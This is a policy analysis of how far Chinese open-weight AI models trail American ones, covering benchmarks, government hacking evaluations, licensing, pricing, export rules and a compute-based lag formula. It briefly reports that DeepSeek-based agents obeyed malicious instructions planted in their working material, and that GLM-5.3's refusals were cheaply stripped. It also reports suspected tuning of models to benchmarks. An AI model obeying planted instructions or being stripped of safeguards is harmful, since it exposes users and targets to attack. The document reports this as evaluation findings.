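Harder tests can reveal a gap that older tests no longer show. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes an example from September 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had nearly closed the gap between open and closed models, but seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview. Existing tests were too easy for o1-preview, so evaluators replaced grade-school mathematics with the AIME exam and other harder questions.

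### Public and private tests

When a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train the model on very similar tasks and keep whatever changes raise the score, even if the model improves little elsewhere. This is harder with a held-out benchmark, whose questions are private.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For most of these benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later.

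About 110 such measurements give an estimated lag for open-weight models of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same results from July 2024 onward. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Training for the tests could explain the difference of about four months, but the authors also point to problems with the private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. On ARC-AGI, closed models receive the questions through their developers' servers, while open-weight models usually run on other companies' servers. Both arrangements could help closed models and make the lag look too long. The three benchmarks that the authors classify as reasoning tests are all private, so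 open-weight models may also do worse on the private tests because they are weaker at reasoning.

The public results are weak in a different way, because the developers supplied many of the scores themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which measurements to keep, although the authors checked its decisions and overruled several.

In CAISI's evaluation, V4 was five percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Both benchmarks test software engineering, but PortBench requires models to rewrite command-line tools in other programming languages, and V4 may just be worse at that. Two tests can't settle the question, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger study.

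Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the usual benchmarks in a way that made it worse at other tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and offers an impression of the model rather than a measurement.

### Who chooses the tests

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long texts.

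Moonshot also reported no scores on the hardest mathematics. In Epoch AI's preliminary tests on FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's reported scores could therefore all be accurate and still make the model look better than it is.

Government evaluators also choose their tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda and argues that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's report suggests a growing one.

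CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, which answers part of this criticism. One of its charts shows only tests on which V4 lagged, but its eight-month estimate also includes the three mathematics tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and performance. It would have had little reason to publish this if it only wanted to disparage Chinese models.

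An evaluator that commits to its tests in advance can still choose subjects in which it expects one country's models to do well.

According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index in July, but scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's broader index, based on preliminary results.

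### Kimi K3's results in hacking tests

K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week after its launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment that found it far behind the leading models in hacking:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | — | 0 | 20 |
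| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A complete attack achieves arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 never did, but it scored 32% because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. The Decoder reports the 76.2% in the table as the leading American models' average.

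The 32 steps make up a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. A human expert would take around 20 hours to complete it. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, so K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, K3 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts.

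The institutes call these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only a few tests, and their overall hacking score for the model depends on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. The gap in what ordinary users can get the models to do may therefore be smaller than the gap in the table.

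A later Chinese model came closer on a different test. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials on 100 tasks, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The two-point difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by mid-September, so the lag on this test may have been little more than five months.

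### Short and long tasks

UK AISI's lag estimate is a range partly because the institute tested models on both short and long tasks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which had four levels of difficulty, from beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then made no further progress. This put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

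UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range for 2026 is shorter, but the institute warns that this range does not show whether open-weight models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how well they perform on long tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

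METR's few results for Chinese models suggest a longer lag than most general indexes do. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous abilities as the leading models of late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking was released in November 2025. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, it had a time horizon of 58 minutes, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

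METR's results for Chinese models are out of date. Its list of updates, which runs to May 2026, includes no Chinese model after K2 Thinking, so it omits V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag comes from a curve fitted to METR's time horizons. Unless Mozilla had newer results, its estimate mostly reflects models from 2025 or earlier.

Newer results would also be harder to interpret. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If the best American models pass that limit, METR can't say how far ahead they are, and a follower that reaches 16 hours may look closer than it is. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

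### How evaluators run open-weight models

Some of the measured lag may arise because evaluators get worse performance from open-weight models than the models are capable of. An evaluator with private questions doesn't want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, so it often uses another company that runs the model and promises to keep no data. Small software errors at that company can lower the model's scores unnoticed. *How far behind are open models?* notes that this would affect private tests most, which could explain some of the difference between private and public results.

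Evaluators can reduce the problem but not rule it out. METR looks for a provider with stable, correct software, then tries different tools and instructions on a small set of tasks before the main test. CAISI checked its setup of V4 against one of DeepSeek's published scores. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and says it probably slightly underestimated their full ability.

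Giving every model the same token limit can also put cheap models at a disadvantage. UK AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. At list prices, that costs about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4, so a user could buy 71 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4 usually stalled early in the attack. But on tasks where models fail partly by chance, comparing them at equal cost would give a shorter lag.

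### Looking back and looking ahead

Most estimates measure how long ago American developers released models that the best Chinese model now matches. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. The two agree if both countries progress along the same path at a steady pace, but they can differ widely just after American developers make a large advance.

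Scaling01's figures for July 2026 put K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's index by the backward-looking measure. But if Chinese models kept improving at their past rate, they would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. At Moonshot's own faster rate, the match would come in December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months.

The latest results, from December, make the lag look short by one measure and long by another. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that on one index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model within 93 days. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. At the start of September, Mozilla had put the best open-weight model only three points behind.

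New American releases during the autumn could explain why the gap in points grew while the backward-looking lag stayed short. Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in its index, so the September and December gaps may not be directly comparable. The gap also depends on which Chinese model is used. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro was already about 10 points behind, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

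### Released and internal models

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Developers finish models before they release them, and the delay may differ between the two countries. If both measures use models of equal ability, the lag between internal models is:

internal lag = released lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to the company's documentation. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but gave access only to selected partners. Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, became generally available on June 9. Anthropic therefore seems to have had a model this capable about three and a half months before the public did, although the February version may have been weaker.

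If Moonshot released K3 one month after finishing it, which is only an assumption, a lag of five months between released models would become a lag of seven and a half months between internal ones. Scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety tests could add about a month to their release delay. In July, Scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because they were unsure which ones the government would let them release.

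Chinese developers have unreleased models too. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, it was still working on the much larger GLM-5.5. The Business Times reports that it hoped to finish training the larger model by the end of the year, so it was probably not holding back a finished version. ByteDance's internal progress is especially hard to judge because most of its leading models are proprietary. Chinese companies rarely publish when their staff first used a model, so outsiders can only guess at the follower's delay in the formula.

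## Why Chinese labs release open weights, and who uses them

Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models, so outsiders can test them without the developers' help. This is a strange choice for a company short of money. Moonshot may have used 20,000 chips for more than a month to train Kimi K3, which anyone can now download for free.

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares Chinese developers to American internet companies that gave away email and social networks and made money from users' attention. The comparison is limited because Google could show advertisements to people who used its free email, while a developer gets neither money nor data when someone runs its model on their own servers.

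### What the developers gain

In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". DeepSeek had no outside investors, so it could take this view more easily than a start-up that needed revenue.

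After the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025, Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, gave more practical reasons for releasing open weights, speaking for himself rather than the company. He thought a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. He also noted that within 24 hours, outsiders had adapted the model to run on Apple computers and produced a compressed 4-bit version, which Moonshot's small team could not have done so quickly.

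Attracting attention matters more to a lab that is behind than to one that is ahead. A closed model that is six months behind gives customers little reason to leave OpenAI. But customers can adapt an open-weight model and keep their data to themselves, which the best American models don't offer. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that even major American companies use Chinese models partly to avoid sending sensitive data to companies like OpenAI. Open weights also help with customers who distrust China, since they can use the models without sending data to a server there.

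Competition pushed some companies to release their weights. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in mid-2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has another reason to release weights, as its chairman, Joe Tsai, has explained publicly. It sells cloud computing, and companies that adopt its Qwen models need servers to run them.

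Free models also limit what rivals can charge. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running it. Lohn argues that cheap Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services and reduce the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier. But the Chinese price war began among domestic companies, with ByteDance's closed model, Doubao. ByteDance cut Doubao's price by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). Domestic competition can therefore explain much of the low pricing, even if there was no plan to weaken American companies.

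### Using other companies' chips

A developer that publishes its weights does not have to supply all the compute for its users. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba does not need to provide chips for that work. US export controls do not affect this use, because they restrict the compute that Chinese companies use, not what American companies run on their own chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote that the open ecosystem lets China innovate near the frontier "despite significant compute constraints", as quoted in iTiger's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*.

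A developer that releases open weights usually earns nothing from requests that others serve. That would be a bad business decision for a company with idle chips, but a company already turning customers away loses much less. Moonshot was in that position soon after it launched K3 on July 16, 2026.

The evidence that Moonshot benefited in this way is stronger than the evidence that it published the weights for this reason. The company uploaded them on July 27, one day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If Moonshot set the schedule before the rush of customers, the shortage cannot have caused the decision, although the company may have anticipated it. Waiting until July 27 also gave Moonshot 11 days as the main seller of K3 while interest was highest.

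### State policy and the push for wide use

China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen conclude that Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology.

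According to the Jamestown Foundation, open weights give Beijing a hedge against American chip controls, help China's own AI chip industry, and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The benefit to the chip industry is plausible because Huawei and Cambricon can tune their software to a model they can inspect in full.

The phrase about international influence resembles the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had by then been publishing weights for about two years, so the plan seems to have endorsed an existing practice. Lin argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, and that more than thirty provincial governments fund rival companies, often against Beijing's priorities.

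State policy probably matters more for how China uses AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Open weights suit this general-purpose approach because a factory or hospital can adapt a free model without waiting for a supplier.

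*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that as cheap models spread through factories, robotics and research, they generate real-world data that developers can use to train better models. China could then gain an advantage that American companies would find hard to copy, even if American models remained ahead on benchmarks. Open weights may make this forecast less likely to come true, because a factory that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends no data to the developer unless the two have agreed to share it.

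Not all the developers share the policymakers' goal. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI. K3 also fits poorly with Lohn's contrast between an American race for capability and a Chinese race for reach, because Moonshot made the model too large for most users to run.

### How labs build on each other's designs

Kimi K2 shows in detail how one Chinese lab builds on another's published work. Before training K2, Moonshot tested alternatives to the design that DeepSeek had published for V3, and its engineer Liu Shaowei wrote that none had clearly beaten it. Moonshot therefore kept the design and changed some of the numbers:

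| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 64 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |

Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Moonshot found that doubling their number reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. On 128,000-token texts, K2 would have needed 83% more computation for inference with 128 heads than with 64. Moonshot therefore halved the number of heads and added experts. It could concentrate on such adjustments because DeepSeek had already shown that the overall design worked at scale.

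DeepSeek has in turn borrowed from Moonshot. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, introduced the Muon algorithm, and a few months later, in February 2025, Moonshot published a way to use it for larger models. DeepSeek later trained V4 with Muon. Z.ai has also borrowed from DeepSeek, using its form of sparse attention in GLM-5 less than five months after DeepSeek published it at the end of September 2025.

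American companies can read the same reports while keeping their own methods secret, and the Commission says some Chinese advances in design and training have become industry standards. Sharing therefore better explains why several Chinese labs have reached a similar level to one another than why they are close to the American frontier.

### What the usage figures count

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the House committees' report. That site is almost certainly Hugging Face. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face put the Chinese share at about 17% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American share. Chinese models have become more popular since, but the two figures may also cover different models.

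Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated systems may download the same model every time they start, and many people try a model once and delete it. Small models get many downloads because they run on ordinary computers. But a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Hugging Face also does not count downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Growth rates can mislead too. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but they started from a low base because DeepSeek was little known outside China before R1.

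Another measure is the number of models that people have derived from a published one. Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 from Qwen. Many of these are compressed copies or experiments that hardly anyone uses. The count also leaves out models that companies keep private, so it can miss the most valuable commercial uses.

OpenRouter counts the tokens that models process, which is a closer measure of real use. A study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, found that Chinese open-weight models handled an average of about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over the year to late 2025, and almost 30% in some weeks. Chinese models led OpenRouter's rankings by March 2026, according to iTiger.

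But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models and compare prices. Most large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's data includes none of that traffic. The data also excludes models that companies run on their own servers, so it undercounts open-weight models in particular. Token shares also differ from shares of spending. If Chinese models handled 60% of tokens at 50 cents per million and American models handled the rest at $5, the Chinese models would account for only 13% of spending.

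There are few good surveys of which models companies use. The most widely repeated figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated in 2025 that about 80% of start-ups building on open models used Chinese ones. Others misreported this as 80% of all start-ups. Casado thought that only 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models, so his estimate implies that 16% to 24% of all start-ups used Chinese ones, and it covers only companies that pitched to one investor. Surveys can also be wrong because managers may not know which model is inside the software they buy.

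### Three American companies

The House committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an Airbnb assistant built on Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive as calling Qwen "fast and cheap".

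These are real uses in a large business but small by industry standards. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange or summary, Airbnb's two systems would process about 1.7 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled about 5,000 times as many on OpenRouter.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting every family that had cost at least $5,000 to run. The total cost of running them could therefore be as low as $125,000. DoorDash said that replacing one model could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

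Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model and sold it under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so neither company's use would appear in sales or spending figures. The committees chose the three companies for an investigation of Chinese models and call them illustrative, so the cases don't show how common such use is.

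China's military uses some of the same model families. IANS reports that a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

### Whether Chinese models are cheaper

In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to CAISI, though the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

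The developers' prices help explain the wide range:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already in the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input but less for everything else. If both models use the same number of tokens and none of the input is cached, V4 is cheaper only when a task produces roughly as much text as it takes in, or more. Programming agents repeatedly send the same growing conversation back to the model, so they benefit from DeepSeek's low price for cached input. A model with low prices per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length.

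CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the results leave out money spent on failures. It also excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than V4 or performed significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model. Against the leading American models, V4 would look much cheaper but less capable.

Three weeks after CAISI published its results, DeepSeek announced that it would make a 75% price cut for V4-Pro permanent. If the cut applied equally to all the prices in the table, and OpenAI kept its prices the same, V4 would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than OpenAI's model on the seven benchmarks.

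K3 is expensive for a Chinese model. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost, according to the Council on Foreign Relations interview. Downloading the model and running it would not save most users money. Its parameters alone would fill about ten H200s, and these chips usually come in servers of eight, so a company would need two servers. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the servers would cost about $35,000 a month, enough to buy almost 12 billion tokens from Moonshot. Only a company that uses the model heavily or needs to keep its data private has good reason to run K3 itself.

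### Thin revenue and closed models

Publishing weights attracts users more reliably than it earns money. Most of these companies lose money, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the commercial future of their open-weight strategies as uncertain. Developers have begun to ask more of large commercial users. Moonshot's 2025 license for K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. But some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

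The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies that also keep some models closed. Alibaba released many smaller Qwen models in 2025 but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, for its own cloud. Alibaba and ByteDance already have millions of customers who could buy a closed model. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less reach, and they publish their best models. This pattern fits commercial motives better than a state order to publish, which would presumably also apply to the largest companies.

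### Beijing's draft export rules

The Chinese government has also considered limiting what companies may release. In mid-2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

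On October 16 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They called the change routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays an explanation from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. For large models, the draft sets thresholds of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability.

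Moonshot probably used only about a fifth of that compute to pre-train K3, but the model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the second limit. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, at roughly 3 trillion, would exceed it too. The rules would not cover selling access to a restricted model through an online service. If the ministries adopt the draft and apply it strictly, Chinese developers would find it easier to sell their largest models abroad as closed services than to publish them.

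The rules have not stopped releases so far. The same account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad. MiniMax confirmed its registration in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange that covered recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Within a week, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that is strong at hacking. A later rule would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

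### The American debate over a ban

After K3's release, Washington again discussed how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings as an alternative to an outright ban. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctioning models built with stolen American technology and pressuring the companies that use them. "You can't use counterfeit goods," he said, as quoted in OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*.

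Supporters of restrictions cite Huawei as a precedent. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later created a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The House chairmen think Chinese models would be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

They also cite security risks. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Bot Mutiny reports that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. In South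 Korea, an attacker who broke into several banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A ban on business use would protect companies from insecure code and hijacked agents, but it would do little about the bank attacks, because criminals can download the weights even if the law forbids it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Anyone can also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model, so that danger is not specific to Chinese ones.

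The comparison with Huawei is also weaker than it sounds. DoorDash says it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer cuts off later versions. The chairmen acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter in July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, saying the restrictions would drive innovation abroad. Many of the signers have a stake in these models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google rent out those chips. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight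 models. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was trying to ban all open-weight models and that the concern was about Chinese ones.

Chinese commentators called the talk of a ban a sign of American anxiety. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who said that restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American industry without stopping China's progress. Part of their argument nevertheless has support in Washington. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the committee chairmen acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and flexibility. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

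In November, the committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal uses. They did not recommend a general ban. They also recommended supporting American open-weight models that could compete, and proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If many companies had to supply one, the lists would provide a far better measure of the use of Chinese models than downloads or OpenRouter rankings do.

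## How far compute explains the lag, and what could change it

Open weights let Chinese developers rely on other companies' chips for inference, but they still need their own or rented chips for training. A simple formula gives the lag that a shortage of training compute should cause. The measured lag is somewhat shorter, so either Chinese developers get help from elsewhere or some of the numbers are wrong.

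### A formula for the lag

Suppose a follower always trains with R times less compute than the leader, and both increase their compute g-fold every year. Training methods also improve, so that each year the same result takes a times less compute, and both developers learn of the improvements immediately. After L years, the follower's compute is worth (g × a)^L times as much as at the start. The follower matches the leader's original model when this factor equals R, which gives

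L = ln R / ln(g × a)

With R = 10, g = 4 and a = 3, the follower's effective compute grows 12-fold every year, so L = ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

A tenfold shortage of compute causes a lag of less than a year because both developers progress so quickly. Each doubling of the ratio R adds 3.3 months to the lag, whether R rises from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Export controls therefore have to change R a great deal to change the lag noticeably.

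McGuire puts g at 4.2, the average yearly growth of frontier training runs since 2018. The value of a is much less certain. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite research on image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Moonshot claims the same 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3 over K2, which it released a year earlier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in January 2025.

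Estimates of R start at about 7, the figure that Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution uses in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Liang reportedly put the ratio between the leading American companies and DeepSeek at 20. With g = 4.2, the formula gives these lags in months:

| Compute gap (R) | a = 2.5 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
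| 20 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 12.7 |

CAISI measured lags of six to eight months in mid-2026, shorter than most of those in the table. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, close to the eight to ten the formula gives for a sevenfold compute gap. A tenfold gap would produce a seven-month lag only if methods improved about twelvefold a year.

In practice, followers do not learn new methods immediately, because they have to work out what the leader did and then start a training run of their own, which takes three months in an example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The whole delay adds to the lag if a capability is impossible without the new method, but only part of it does if older methods still improve with more compute. In that second case, using every method six months late would add 6 × ln a / ln(g × a) months, or 2.6 months when a = 3. Either way, the predicted lag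 gets longer and fits the measurements less well.

The formula also assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If controls froze the follower's compute at a tenth of the leader's current level while methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the follower would need ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years to match today's best American model. Slowing the growth of China's compute could therefore lengthen the lag more than the present compute ratio implies.

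### Why the measured lag is shorter

Solving the formula for the compute gap gives R = (g × a)^L. With a = 3, a lag of six to eight months corresponds to a 3.5- to 5.4-fold gap, about half of what most analysts estimate. Something seems to be helping Chinese developers about as much as doubling their compute would.

#### Help from the leaders

Epoch AI asks whether followers could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by learning from leaders. It points out that a technique helps a follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than the leader.

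It is unclear whether better methods that the followers develop themselves pass this test. A compute shortage encourages engineers to try risky ideas that could save compute, and a failed experiment wastes less on a small training run than on a large one. But developers need compute to find and test new methods, and some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute the larger the model. American companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

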